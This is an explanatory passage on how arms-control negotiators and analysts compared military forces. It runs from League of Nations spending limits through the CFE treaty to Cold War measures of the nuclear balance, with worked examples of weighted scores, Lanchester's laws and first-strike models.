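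The French general staff had rejected limits on military spending in December 1920, when the League's Assembly proposed that governments not raise theirs for two years. The staff objected that states drew up their budgets differently, that an army could hide the cost of improving its weapons, that prices changed from year to year, and that a budget left out industrial power. But by 1927 France was the leading advocate of spending limits. Chirouf found an explanation in a 1928 report by the French delegation, which had proposed limiting spending to avoid the "inconvenience" of a direct limit on weapons in service. France had large stocks left from the war, which a cap on new spending would not reduce. Germany had lost much of its equipment and would have had to replace it under the cap.

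The commission adopted the French method. Under Articles 10 and 24 of the League of Nations' *Draft Convention* (1930), each state would limit its annual spending on the upkeep, purchase and manufacture of land and naval war material. For land weapons, the delegates approved the principle of limiting spending by 16 votes to 3, with 6 abstentions. They split 9 to 9 on limiting the weapons directly, and voted 11 to 9 against combining the two methods. They left the sums for the disarmament conference to set.

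How much force a budget buys depends on prices. If prices fall by a quarter, the same budget buys a third more. Prices fell steeply after 1929, and in 1931 some countries left the gold standard while others stayed on it, so a limit that was fair when governments signed it could soon favor one of them. In the League of Nations' *Report of the Technical Committee* (1933), the conference's budget experts wanted limits stated in national currencies and worked on procedures for adjusting them when purchasing power changed.

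Differences in pay made comparison harder still. Suppose that Northland and Southland each spend 200 million crowns a year and keep 100,000 soldiers. Northland conscripts its men for one year and pays them 500 crowns each, which leaves 150 million for weapons and everything else. Southland hires volunteers for ten years at 1,500 crowns a year and has only 50 million left. Northland can buy three times as much equipment, but fewer of its soldiers are ready to fight, so it is not obvious which army is stronger. French delegates calculated that if basic training takes six months, an army of 100,000 on one-year service has 50,000 men available at any time, while one on ten-year service has 95,000.

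Governments could also hide military spending or record it outside the war ministry's accounts. The experts had to look for it in colonial and local budgets, special funds, loans, deferred payments and subsidies to private arms firms. Some services, such as aviation, mixed civil and military work. The experts concluded that even their standard statement of expenditure did not allow anyone to compare countries' armaments, and that at best it could show whether a government was keeping to its own limit.

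Even a comparison of one country with its own past depended on the starting year. French delegates liked to measure from 1913, when Europe was on the eve of war, because that made later budgets look modest. The League of Nations commission that examined the idea in 1923 had objected that a year of tension was a poor standard for reducing armaments.

The United Nations faced the same problems half a century later. In 1973 the General Assembly adopted a Soviet proposal calling on the five permanent members of the Security Council to cut their military budgets by 10 percent. UN experts then designed a standard form for reporting military spending, which came into use in the early 1980s. They also worked on military price indexes and on exchange rates that would reflect what each currency could buy. Governments still file the reports voluntarily, but the proposed cut never became a treaty.

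### What the drafters did with war potential

The 1930 draft set no limit on heavy industry, population or trained reserves, but it did cover some civilians and civilian equipment that a government could use in war at short notice. Article 4 counted police, customs officials and forest guards toward the limits on personnel if their training and equipment made them usable "without measures of mobilisation". Article 19 banned peacetime preparations for arming merchant ships, but allowed owners to strengthen decks for guns of up to 6.1 inches, which included the 6-inch guns that worried the American navy. Article 8 let a state lengthen conscript service if a fall in births left it short of men.

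The budget experts of 1933 made a similar distinction. They left subsidies to arms firms and the cost of preparing industry for mobilization out of their main list of defense spending, and listed the subsidies separately.

Governments never tested these rules. The disarmament conference opened in Geneva in February 1932, and *Address Delivered by the Honorable Hugh S. Gibson* (1932) called it the first world conference on limiting and reducing arms. Germany walked out in October 1933, and the delegates never agreed on a treaty. The League of Nations' *Conference Documents* (1936) accompany the minutes of the conference's General Commission, which stop in June 1934.

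The drafters had switched to judging civilian assets by how close they were to being ready for war, rather than by whether they would be useful in one. This kind of rule gives inspectors something definite to look for, such as a gun mounting on a liner, and does not restrict ordinary commerce. It does not answer the French complaint, because the country with more industry keeps its advantage in a long war. It also works only if conversion is slow and visible enough for a rival to respond. Converting a liner takes guns and time in a dockyard, but the French defense council feared that aircraft and chemical plants could be converted much faster. A data center might switch from commercial to military AI work with no outward change.

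## How are tanks, aircraft and troops compared?

The Geneva conference ended without limiting any army, and the problem of comparing armies arose again in the Cold War. NATO, the alliance of the United States, Canada and most of Western Europe, faced the Warsaw Pact, the alliance of the Soviet Union and its Eastern European allies. Their strongest forces were on either side of the border between West and East Germany. American analysts spent two decades refining ways to measure the balance between these forces, but the treaty that finally limited them relied on a simple count of weapons.

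### Raw counts

In 1987 the U.S. Defense Department estimated that the Warsaw Pact had 230 divisions and 52,000 tanks, against NATO's 121 divisions and 24,250 tanks. A division is a large army unit whose size varies between armies. An American heavy division had more than 16,000 soldiers and a Soviet tank division about 10,500, so comparing the number of divisions overstated the Pact's strength. NATO could even come out slightly ahead in active ground troops if the analyst included France and Spain and left out Pact forces that would not go to central Europe.

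The alliances did not agree on the number of tanks either. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *We Say/They Say* set out the counts that each of them published in 1988 and 1989:

| Who counted | Pact tanks | NATO tanks | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| NATO | 51,500 | 16,424 | 3.1 to 1 |
| Warsaw Pact | 59,470 | 30,690 | 1.9 to 1 |

The Warsaw Pact reported 8,000 more Pact tanks than NATO had counted, and nearly twice as many NATO tanks as NATO itself reported. Part of the gap came from different counting rules, for example on tanks in storage. An independent institute in London counted 53,000 Pact tanks and 22,200 NATO tanks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NATO Report Cites East Bloc Superiority*.

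The Warsaw Pact did not deny that it had more tanks, but argued that NATO's lead in antitank weapons, fighter-bombers and battle-ready divisions made up for them, leaving the two sides roughly equal. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Sees Massaging of Numbers in Warsaw Pact Data* reported that NATO's supreme commander, General John Galvin, said he "definitely" disagreed. To settle the disagreement, someone would have to decide how many antitank missiles offset a tank.

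### Weighted scores

The U.S. Army had been trying to do this since the early 1970s with a method called WEI/WUV, which officers pronounced "wee-wuv". It uses two numbers. The weapon effectiveness index (WEI) compares a weapon with others of the same kind. The M60A1 tank was the standard at 1.00, and the newer M1A1 scored 1.34 for its better firepower, mobility and protection. The weighted unit value (WUV) compares one kind of weapon with another, and the Army set it by pooling the opinions of military experts. For defensive operations in Europe a tank had a weight of 94, an artillery piece 99, an armored personnel carrier 30 and a rifle about 4. A unit's score is the sum, over all its weapons, of

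number × WEI × WUV.

Analysts then divided the score by 130,458, the score of a standard American armored division, to express it in armored division equivalents. One sample division scored 122,305 points, or 0.94 equivalents. Its rifles and machine guns contributed 10,088 points, more than the 9,504 from all its howitzers and rocket launchers. The small arms scored higher because the division had 2,000 rifles and only 93 artillery pieces, although few officers would have traded the artillery for the rifles.

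The weights can decide which of two armies comes out ahead. Suppose that Northland has 300 tanks and 100 artillery pieces, Southland has 200 of each, and every weapon has an index of 1.00. A second panel of experts, thinking about attack instead of defense, might rate tanks higher and artillery lower:

| Weights | Northland | Southland | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tank 94, artillery 99 | 38,100 | 38,600 | Southland |
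| Tank 110, artillery 90 | 42,000 | 40,000 | Northland |

Neither army has changed. Northland has 100 more tanks and Southland 100 more guns, so whichever weapon the experts prefer determines the result.

Scores corrected some of the errors in raw counts. In central Europe in the late 1980s, the Warsaw Pact could eventually bring up 121 divisions against NATO's 72, a ratio of 1.7 to 1. In armored division equivalents, the ratio was about 1.5 to 1 (75 against 49), because NATO's divisions were larger and mostly had better weapons. But the ratio also depended on when the forces were counted, since only 40 of the Pact's divisions were already in East Germany or Czechoslovakia, and estimates of how long the rest would take to arrive ranged from just over two weeks to four months.

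The method left out training, supply, communications and medical care. Lussier (1990), in *Budgetary and Military Effects of a Treaty Limiting Conventional Forces in Europe*, used it for the U.S. Congress but called it crude and warned that it could not predict the outcome of a war. The Dupuy Institute's *How Does the U.S. Army Calculate Combat Power?* (2017) reports that the Defense Department widely adopted the scores, then gradually abandoned them for official use because they were so subjective. No better method replaced them, and Army staff officers later used a spreadsheet of new firepower scores and a rule that attackers need three times the defender's strength, for which the Dupuy Institute found no clear historical basis.

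### Lanchester's square law

Twice as many weapons earn twice the WEI/WUV score. Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer, argued in 1916 that in modern battle numbers matter more than that. When every gun can fire at any enemy, a side's losses per hour depend on how many enemies are shooting at it. Let N and S be the tanks that Northland and Southland have left, and let each tank destroy enemy tanks at a rate k. Then

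dN/dt = −kS and dS/dt = −kN.

Dividing the first equation by the second gives N dN = S dS, which means that N² − S² stays constant throughout the battle. If Northland starts with 1,000 tanks and Southland with 800, the constant is

1,000² − 800² = 360,000.

So when Southland has lost all 800 of its tanks, Northland has lost 400 and has √360,000 = 600 left. Northland started with 1.25 times as many tanks, so Southland's would need to be 1.25² ≈ 1.56 times as effective to fight to a draw. A side outnumbered three to one would need weapons nine times as effective.

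The same forces produce a different result if Southland can fight the two halves of Northland's army one at a time. After fighting the first 500 tanks, Southland has √(640,000 − 250,000) ≈ 624 left. After fighting the second 500, it has √(390,000 − 250,000) ≈ 374 left and has destroyed all 1,000 of Northland's tanks.

Lanchester also proposed a second law for conditions in which concentrating forces brings no benefit, for instance because a smaller force is harder to find. Each side's losses then depend on the product of the two armies' sizes, and if the tanks are equally good, N − S stays constant. Northland would finish the original battle with 200 tanks instead of 600. An analyst therefore has to know what kind of fighting to expect before choosing the equation.

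### Models of a campaign

WEI/WUV is a static measure, meaning that it compares what each side owns without simulating a war. Dynamic measures compare what each side would have left, or would have won, after a modeled war, and Lanchester's laws are the simplest of these. In *The Calculus of Conventional War*, Epstein (1985) urged analysts to go beyond comparing inventories, but without using Lanchester's equations. *Epstein's Adaptive Model of War* points out that those equations do not distinguish an attacker from a defender. Epstein's own model starts from that distinction.

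In Epstein's model, each side has a rate of loss it will accept. If a defender will accept losing 5 percent of its force a day and is losing 8 percent, it retreats faster the next day, which lowers its losses but gives up more territory. The attacker also adjusts how hard it presses. This is closer to how armies behave than assuming they fight until one side is destroyed, but the analyst has to supply the thresholds, and nobody can observe in peacetime how many casualties a government will accept.

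The political scientist Stephen Biddle put more weight on how armies use their forces. Since the First World War, the more successful armies have survived modern firepower by spreading out, using cover, moving in small groups while others fire to pin down the enemy, and defending in depth with reserves behind the front. Biddle compared battles in which these methods and the material balance would predict different results. In March 1918, German infantry who had mastered these methods broke through British lines in France, where earlier attackers with similar weapons and better odds had failed. In July 1944, British forces near Caen had far more tanks and aircraft than the Germans, but their attack stalled against deep German defenses.

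Those cases are good evidence that skill can outweigh numbers. They are less useful for estimates made before a war, because Biddle could study how the armies had fought.

### Two tests: the Gulf in 1991 and Ukraine in 2022

After Iraq occupied Kuwait in August 1990, an American-led coalition prepared to drive it out, and several analysts published forecasts of the casualties. The Dupuy Institute's *Assessing the 1990-1991 Gulf War Forecasts* (2016) lists Epstein among these analysts, along with the military historian Trevor Dupuy and the political scientists Barry Posen and John Mearsheimer. All the published forecasts were too high, the best by a factor of three, the next best by a factor of six, and most by a factor of more than ten. Some official projections reportedly missed by a factor of more than 200.

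In fact the coalition lost fewer than one soldier in every 3,000. In *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"* (Institute for Defense Analyses, 1997), Biddle attributed this to an interaction between new technology and a large gap in skill. Iraqi units left their vehicles exposed and posted few sentries, which made the coalition's long-range sights and guns far deadlier than they would have been against a better army. A model that adds separate bonuses for better weapons and better training would leave out their combined effect.

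Forecasters misjudged the losses that victory would involve in 1991, and in 2022 many wrongly expected Russia to win quickly. *The Russia-Ukraine War*, by Eliot Cohen and Phillips O'Brien for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), found that experts had "grossly overestimated" Russia's forces and expected a quick and decisive war. Their pessimism about Ukraine's chances held back military aid before the fighting began.

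CNAS (2022), another Washington research institute, pointed to falsified reports inside the Russian military and to an invasion plan that ignored Russia's own doctrine and had no single commander. Even an accurate count of Russian tanks would not reveal these problems. The National Interest's *Why Did the Experts Fail to Predict Russia's Invasion of Ukraine?* (2024) defended the analysts by arguing that wars are inherently hard to predict. That is a fair defense, but it is also a reason not to base a treaty on forecasts.

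Numbers still mattered. Kofman, in a book chapter also titled *The Russia-Ukraine War*, writes that after the first month the fighting began to follow the historical pattern of large conventional wars. Even then, a larger army did not bring rapid success. CSIS (2025) calculated that Russian forces in areas such as Kharkiv were advancing about 50 meters a day, compared with 80 for the British and French on the Somme in 1916.

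### The dispute in Vienna

NATO and Warsaw Pact diplomats began talks on Mutual and Balanced Force Reductions (MBFR) in Vienna in October 1973. They tried to limit the number of soldiers in central Europe, which looked much simpler to measure than combat power. NATO proposed that each alliance cut its ground troops there to about 700,000. It estimated that the Pact had 925,000 and that NATO had 777,000.

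The Warsaw Pact gave no figures until June 1976, when it reported 805,000 ground troops. NATO updated its own data that December, which left the two sides' counts of Pact soldiers more than 150,000 apart. *Negotiating European Security* (Brady, 1981) reports that NATO had to cut about 91,000 soldiers to reach the ceiling, while the Pact had to cut 105,000 by its own figures or more than 260,000 by NATO's. The reductions would be nearly equal on the Pact's figures, but on NATO's the Pact would have to cut almost three soldiers for every one NATO cut.

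Some of the gap may have come from different counting rules. NATO counted everyone in an army uniform, while the Pact counted everyone who did a job that ground forces normally do. A uniformed soldier building a railway would count under NATO's rule but perhaps not under the Pact's. NATO asked for figures division by division to find out where the missing soldiers were. The Pact replied that NATO was using the dispute to extract information about how Pact forces were organized.

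In June 1978 the Pact accepted the ceiling of 700,000, which NATO had wanted from the start, but only if NATO accepted the Pact's figures. The two sides exchanged new data in 1980, which left the gap at about 150,000. The talks ended in 1989 without an agreement.

Better data would probably not have been enough. The Pact also wanted limits on each country's forces, chiefly to restrain West Germany, which supplied nearly half of NATO's troops in the area. Bluth, a scholar of international relations who used newly opened Eastern archives, found that the Pact had sought to preserve its own advantages while constraining West Germany. Some Western critics thought equal ceilings would favor the Soviet Union, which could send reinforcements overland while the United States had to ship them across the Atlantic.

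### Equal ceilings on five classes of weapon

The Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev broke the deadlock in December 1988, when he announced that the Soviet Union would withdraw 50,000 troops from Eastern Europe without waiting for a treaty. The next month the Pact published its first comprehensive data on its forces. American officials told the Los Angeles Times that the figures were "in the right ballpark" (*East Bloc Data on Conventional Forces May Ease Talks*). New talks opened in March 1989, and on November 19, 1990, twenty-two states signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE).

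The treaty covered Europe from the Atlantic to the Ural Mountains. It gave the two alliances equal ceilings on five classes of weapon and also limited how much of the total any one country could hold. The table sets the ceilings beside Lussier's figures for what each alliance had before the treaty:

| Class | NATO before | Pact before | Ceiling for each alliance | Limit for any one country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
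| Battle tanks | 23,000 | 59,800 | 20,000 | 13,300 |
| Armored combat vehicles | 34,025 | 74,000 | 30,000 | 20,000 |
| Artillery | 17,700 | 46,270 | 20,000 | 13,700 |
| Combat aircraft | 5,700 | 10,400 | 6,800 | 5,150 |
| Attack helicopters | 2,235 | 3,500 | 2,000 | 1,500 |

By these figures, the Pact had to give up two-thirds of its tanks and NATO about an eighth. The ceilings for artillery and aircraft were higher than what NATO already had.

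Each weapon counted as one regardless of quality, so the treaty had to define each class. In the treaty text, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduces, a battle tank is an armored vehicle that weighs at least 16.5 metric tons unladen and has a gun of at least 75 millimeters that can rotate 360 degrees. Artillery means guns, howitzers, mortars and rocket launchers of 100 millimeters or more. An attack helicopter must have guided weapons and an integrated system for aiming them. Slightly lighter tanks were still limited, because a vehicle of six tons or more with a 75-millimeter gun fell into a subclass of armored combat vehicles with its own ceiling of 1,500.

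The treaty ignored the quality of weapons, but it limited where they could be and how quickly they could be used. The parties mainly wanted to prevent a surprise attack, so they set up nested zones around central Europe, with lower ceilings in the inner zones. In the innermost zone, which ran from the Low Countries to Poland and Hungary, each alliance could keep only 7,500 tanks in active units. Of the 20,000 tanks each alliance could have overall, at least 3,500 had to be kept in storage sites with a continuous fence and no more than three gates. A state had to give 42 days' notice before removing weapons from storage, except for small numbers taken out for maintenance. The treaty also limited armored vehicles that lay bridges, because an army advancing across Europe would need them to cross rivers.

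Each state gave the others data on its weapons every year and had to accept inspections. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe Fact Sheet* (2022) lists on-site and challenge inspections, as well as monitoring of the destruction of surplus weapons. The treaty did not limit troop numbers, on which the Vienna negotiators had failed to agree. The parties agreed on troop limits separately in 1992.

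### Missing tanks and coastal defense

The new counting rules met a serious challenge on the day the treaty was signed, when the Soviet Union handed over data that differed sharply from its earlier figures. According to a history on the Federation of American Scientists website, American officials put the shortfall at 20,000 to 40,000 items, including 6,000 to 11,000 tanks. The Soviet Union said its army had moved much of the equipment east of the Urals, where the treaty did not apply. Analysts later found documents that supported this.

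A smaller group of weapons caused more trouble. The Soviet Union had reassigned them to naval infantry, coastal defense and other forces, and maintained that the treaty did not cover those units. Negotiators at the Vienna talks had also argued about whether to count something by what it is or by the job it does, but this time the treaty's text answered the question. The Federation of American Scientists' *Article III* explains that every weapon of the five classes in the area counted unless it met a listed exception, whichever organization held it. In February 1991 the American secretary of state said that the president would not send the treaty to the Senate. Four months later the Soviet Union agreed to make equivalent reductions, and the treaty took effect in 1992.

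### How the treaty lost its balance

The parties to the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe destroyed or converted tens of thousands of weapons. But the treaty balanced NATO against the Warsaw Pact, which dissolved in 1991, eight months after the signing. The Soviet Union dissolved that December, and in May 1992 its successor states divided the Soviet allowance in an agreement signed at Tashkent (Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, 2023). When Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic joined NATO in 1999, their tanks still counted toward the ceiling of the old eastern group.

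That year the parties signed a revised treaty with ceilings for each country instead of each alliance. NATO members would not ratify it until Russia withdrew its troops from Georgia and Moldova. Russia stopped carrying out the original treaty in 2007. Other members kept exchanging data, and the UK government (2014) was still publishing their holdings. Russia formally withdrew in November 2023, during its full-scale war in Ukraine, and NATO's members then suspended their participation.

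Inspectors could count tanks as well in 2007 as in 1992, but the parties no longer agreed on which forces to count on each side. No better unit for comparing forces would have restored that agreement.

### Five to two to two

The states that emerged from Yugoslavia limited the same five classes of weapon but had unequal ceilings. The Dayton accords, which ended the war in Bosnia in 1995, required them to negotiate limits and specified a ratio that would apply if they failed to agree within 180 days. According to the Office of the High Representative's *Agreement on Regional Stabilization*, this fallback allowed Yugoslavia, by then only Serbia and Montenegro, 75 percent of its existing holdings. Croatia and Bosnia could each have 30 percent of Yugoslavia's holdings, making the ratio 5:2:2. The governments signed an agreement with that ratio in Florence in June 1996.

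According to the Arms Control Association, the ratio was based on population, not on an estimate of fighting strength. Its effect depended on which parties would fight together. The Federation of Bosniaks and Croats received two thirds of Bosnia's share, and the Serb republic received one third. If the Bosnian Serbs sided with Yugoslavia and the Federation with Croatia, as they broadly had during the war, the shares would be 5⅔ to 3⅓, or 1.7 to 1 in favor of the Serbs.

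The parties carried out the agreement anyway. The OSCE, the European security organization that oversaw it, counted 185 inspections since August 1996 and found that the parties had cut slightly more than the ceilings required. The limits may not have constrained the parties much. Croatia's foreign minister told the news agency Hina that the pact allowed Croatia to update its arms instead of disarming. Foreign troops were also keeping the peace in Bosnia, so no government had to rely on the ratio alone for its safety.

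### Why negotiators did not use the analysts' scores

If NATO had proposed in 1989 to limit each alliance to 50 armored division equivalents, the Soviet Union would have had to accept an American estimate of how its tanks compared with the M1A1. Each side would also have gained by rating its own weapons low, and the naval yardstick had run into the same difficulty sixty years earlier. To defend its figures, NATO might have had to reveal what it knew about the weak points of Soviet armor. The two sides would also have had to negotiate again whenever either of them introduced a new model.

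Dynamic models would have been even harder to agree on, because the parties would have had to sign a document specifying who would attack whom, where, and after how much warning in the war they were trying to prevent. Biddle's evidence suggests that skill is the most important factor, but no government will let a rival assess its officers, and a treaty cannot require an army to become less skilled. Equipment is easier to verify, since an inspector can use a tape measure to check whether a vehicle has a 75-millimeter gun.

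Because CFE counted tanks without adjusting for quality, a country could replace an M60A1 with an M1A1, which the Army's own index rated 34 percent more effective, without changing its count. The negotiators could tolerate errors of that size because the cuts were so large and the zones and storage rules made a surprise attack difficult even for an army with better tanks.

Scores were still useful to a government deciding whether to sign. Lussier applied the WEI/WUV method, and a similar one for aircraft, to NATO's proposed ceilings. Under those ceilings, the Pact's advantage on the ground would fall from 1.6 to 1 to rough equality, and NATO would lead in the air by 1.4 to 1. Congress could use that estimate without Soviet agreement on any of its weights. The same calculations showed how much the balance depended on whether the Pact's Eastern European members would fight beside the Soviet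 Union. After the reductions the Pact had already announced, but before any treaty cuts, it had a ground advantage of 1.3 to 1 if they fought and no advantage if they didn't.

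## How are nuclear arsenals compared?

By the late 1970s American analysts had more than a dozen measures of the Soviet-American nuclear balance, and which side was ahead depended on the measure. This was true even though nuclear forces should be easier to compare than armies. A nuclear warhead does much the same damage whoever fires it, while a tank's value depends heavily on its crew, its supplies and the terrain.

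The comparisons covered strategic weapons, meaning those that could hit the other country's homeland from far away: intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), mostly in underground silos, missiles on submarines, and heavy bombers. In the mid-1960s the United States led on every simple measure, so the choice of measure hardly mattered. Ten years later, which country was ahead depended on the measure. The CIA's *US-USSR Offensive Strategic Force Balance* (1976) put the Soviet Union ahead on three of the five measures described below and the United States ahead on the other two.

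### Five static measures

The simplest measure is the number of launchers, counting each silo, submarine missile tube and bomber as one. Santa Fe Corporation's *Measures and Trends U.S. and U.S.S.R. Strategic Force Effectiveness* (1978), written for the Pentagon's Defense Nuclear Agency, explains why analysts counted launchers instead of missiles. Spare missiles were easier to hide than silos, and silos would take so long to reload that spares would add little to a first attack.

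The second measure is the number of warheads. In 1970 the United States began to deploy missiles that carried several warheads and could aim each at a different target. Warhead counts then became a better guide than launcher counts to how many targets a country could attack.

Throw-weight is the weight of everything a missile can carry toward its target, including warheads, decoys and the device that releases them. It indicates potential, because a country can later add warheads to a large missile. Before the SALT II treaty was complete, Friel wrote that the main Soviet missiles had three and a half to ten times the throw-weight of the American Minuteman.

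The last two measures estimate destructive power. A warhead's blast radius grows with the cube root of its yield, so the area it destroys grows with the yield to the power 2/3. For N warheads that each yield Y megatons,

equivalent megatonnage = N × Y^(2/3).

An 8-megaton warhead therefore counts as four 1-megaton warheads, not eight. This suits large, soft targets such as cities. A missile silo is small and built to withstand blast, so accuracy matters more. Analysts describe accuracy by the circular error probable (CEP), the radius of the circle around the target within which half the warheads would land. Then

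lethality = N × Y^(2/3) / CEP².

Halving a warhead's aiming error multiplies its lethality by four, the same improvement as increasing its yield eightfold.

Suppose Northland has 400 missiles, each with a throw-weight of 1 ton, three 0.125-megaton warheads, and a CEP of 0.1 nautical miles (about 185 meters). Southland has 600 missiles, each with a throw-weight of 2 tons, one 1-megaton warhead, and a CEP of 0.25 nautical miles. Northland's equivalent megatonnage is 1,200 × 0.25 = 300, and its lethality is 300/0.01 = 30,000.

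| Measure | Northland | Southland | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launchers | 400 | 600 | Southland |
| Warheads | 1,200 | 600 | Northland |
| Throw-weight (tons) | 400 | 1,200 | Southland |
| Equivalent megatonnage | 300 | 600 | Southland |
| Lethality | 30,000 | 9,600 | Northland |

The real balance in 1976 had the same pattern, with the United States in Northland's place. A lead in lethality can also disappear quickly. If Southland halves its aiming error with better guidance, its lethality rises to 38,400 and exceeds Northland's, although its silos would look the same from a satellite.

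The formulas themselves involve choices. The CIA raised yield to the power 1/2 instead of 2/3 for warheads above 1 megaton, because their blast would often extend beyond the edge of a city. America's 54 Titan missiles, with 9-megaton warheads, count as about 234 equivalent megatons with an exponent of 2/3 and 162 with 1/2. A warhead's lethality score approaches infinity as its aiming error approaches zero, although one warhead can destroy only one silo. The CIA therefore capped the score of any single warhead.

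Throw-weight had no obvious equivalent for bombers. The Soviet Union was far ahead in missile throw-weight, but when the CIA added the weight of the weapons that bombers carried, it found a rough balance.

### Modeling a first strike

None of these measures accounts for who attacks first. A submarine in port has as many warheads as one at sea but is much easier to destroy. The CIA noted that about half of America's missile submarines were at sea at any time, while no more than 15 percent of Soviet ones were normally on patrol.

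Dynamic measures try to include such differences. A model of a nuclear attack starts from the chance that one warhead destroys one silo. If shots scatter around the target in the usual bell-shaped pattern, that chance is

P = 1 − 0.5^((LR/CEP)²)

where LR, the lethal radius, is how close the warhead has to land. Santa Fe Corporation gives an approximation for it in nautical miles,

LR = (16 × Y / h)^(1/3)

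where h is the blast pressure that the silo can withstand, in pounds per square inch (psi).

Suppose Southland replaces 100 of its missiles with larger ones, each carrying eight 1-megaton warheads with a CEP of 0.2 nautical miles. It fires these 800 warheads at Northland's 400 silos, two at each. The silos can withstand 2,000 psi, so the lethal radius is (16/2,000)^(1/3) = 0.2 nautical miles. That equals the CEP, so P is 0.5.

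Some warheads will fail to arrive. If each has a 75 percent chance of working and the two aimed at a silo come from different missiles, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.25² ≈ 0.94. The second warhead helps only if the first fails, because the first explosion would probably destroy or deflect it, an effect known as fratricide. The chance of destroying a silo is therefore 0.94 × 0.5 ≈ 0.47. About 212 of Northland's missiles survive, with 638 warheads.

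Southland has used 100 missiles to destroy 188. If each missile had carried only one warhead, Southland would have needed 800 missiles to do the same damage. This is why missiles with many warheads made a first strike look more attractive.

Whether the attack improved Southland's position still depends on whether one counts launchers or warheads. Its lead in launchers grows from 200 (600 against 400) to 288 (500 against 212), but its lead of 100 warheads (1,300 against 1,200) becomes a deficit of 138 (500 against 638).

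### Which assumptions drive the result

The next table changes one assumption at a time:

| Assumption changed | Northland warheads surviving, out of 1,200 |
|---|---|
| None | 638 |
| Warheads 90 percent reliable instead of 75 | 606 |
| No fratricide, so both warheads can explode | 469 |
| Yield of 2 megatons instead of 1 | 449 |
| Silos withstand 1,000 psi instead of 2,000 | 449 |
| CEP of 0.1 nautical miles instead of 0.2 | 145 |

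Accuracy matters most to the outcome of a first strike, a conclusion Santa Fe Corporation also reached when it varied accuracy, yield and silo hardness in its own model. But accuracy is hard to know. American test missiles flew across the Pacific to Kwajalein, while in a war missiles would have flown over the Arctic, where small differences in gravity could push them off course. Silo hardness was uncertain too, since a treaty barred the atmospheric nuclear tests that could have measured it.

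The Congressional Budget Office's *Counterforce Issues for the U.S. Strategic Nuclear Forces* (1978) estimated how many of the 1,054 American ICBMs a Soviet attack would destroy at different levels of accuracy. It modeled an attack by 264 SS-18 missiles with eight warheads each. With a CEP of 1,500 feet, the attack would destroy about 40 percent of the American missiles. At 1,200 feet it would destroy about 55 percent, and at 600 feet more than 90 percent.

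Those were best estimates, and a planner who wanted to disarm the United States could not have relied on them. When the Budget Office varied accuracy, yield, reliability and hardness within reasonable limits, the share of missiles surviving the 1,200-foot attack ranged from 30 to 60 percent. Even in the 600-foot case, there was a 5 percent chance that 250 missiles would survive instead of the estimated 100. Bennett (1980), in the RAND study *How to Assess the Survivability of U.S. ICBMs*, also concluded that the Soviet Union would run a very high risk in any such attack.

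The planner would also have had to consider the rest of the American force. In the Budget Office's figures, ICBMs carried only 2,154 of about 9,850 American warheads, and submarines carried more than 5,000.

A model can also estimate how much damage the surviving weapons could do in retaliation, but the result depends on the targets. Santa Fe Corporation scored each side's surviving weapons against three mixes of cities, other soft targets and silos. Raising the share of silos favored the United States, whose missiles were more accurate. To use such a score as a treaty limit, the United States and the Soviet Union would have had to agree on which targets to include.

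### What the treaties counted

Negotiators at the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) chose to limit missile launchers, which satellites could count. Their 1972 interim agreement froze the number of launchers, allowing the United States up to 1,710 and the Soviet Union up to 2,359. It left out bombers, in which the United States was ahead, and did not limit warheads. An American submarine with 16 Poseidon missiles counted as 16 launchers, although it could carry about 160 warheads.

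American officials could defend the unequal numbers by pointing to what the agreement left out, but many senators disliked them. Senator Henry Jackson won an amendment asking the president to seek a future treaty that would not limit the United States to lower levels of intercontinental forces than the Soviet Union. After that, an agreement with unequal totals had little chance in the Senate, even if analysts argued that other advantages offset the difference.

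In November 1974 President Gerald Ford and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev met at Vladivostok and agreed on equal totals. Each side could have up to 2,400 launchers, this time including bombers, and up to 1,320 of them could be missiles with multiple warheads. The SALT II treaty of 1979 kept the totals equal and would have lowered the overall ceiling to 2,250.

Satellites could not show how many warheads a missile carried, so SALT II used a counting rule. Once a country had tested a type of missile with multiple warheads, every missile of that type counted as having them. The treaty also barred each side from putting more warheads on an existing type of ICBM than it had already tested. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, President Jimmy Carter asked the Senate to stop considering SALT II, and it never voted on the treaty. Both governments still broadly observed the limits for several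 years.

Equal launcher totals did not address the fear of a first strike. The Budget Office expected SALT II to leave the Soviet Union free to deploy its new ICBMs with multiple warheads. START I, the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of 1991, therefore limited warheads and throw-weight as well as launchers. Each side could have up to 1,600 missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads, of which no more than 4,900 could be on ballistic missiles. The treaty counted missile warheads by attributing a fixed number to each type of missile, such as three to the Minuteman III and ten to the SS-18. It also capped the total throw-weight of each side's ballistic missiles at 3,600 metric tons, which required the Soviet Union to cut its total by nearly half, while the American total was already below the cap.

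START I counted bombers as carrying fewer warheads than they could. A bomber without long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as one warhead, however many bombs it could carry. Most American bombers with such missiles counted as ten, although the treaty allowed them to carry twenty. The military rationale was that a bomber takes hours to arrive, which makes it a poor weapon for a surprise attack on silos, and that air defenses might shoot it down.

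Attributed warhead numbers became less accurate as both sides removed warheads from their missiles. The Moscow Treaty of 2002 limited each side to between 1,700 and 2,200 warheads but did not specify how to count them. New START, signed in 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 deployed and non-deployed launchers and bombers. Under New START, the two sides counted the warheads actually on each deployed missile, and inspectors could check the number on a missile they selected.

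Bombers were again the exception, and each counted as one warhead. Neither country normally kept nuclear weapons loaded on its bombers, so an actual count would have been close to zero. But a B-52 can carry 20 nuclear cruise missiles, so 60 B-52s would count as 60 warheads under the treaty but could carry 1,200, more than three-quarters of the ceiling. The rule worked because both governments accepted the undercount and had no plans to rely on it for a surprise attack.

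### Aircraft with more than one use

Bombers raised another problem, because many aircraft can carry either nuclear or conventional weapons, and some can fly between continents only under certain conditions. The longest dispute was over the Soviet bomber that NATO called the Backfire, which could reach the United States if it refueled in the air or did not return home. Moscow called it a medium bomber for use near Soviet borders and wanted it left out of the totals.

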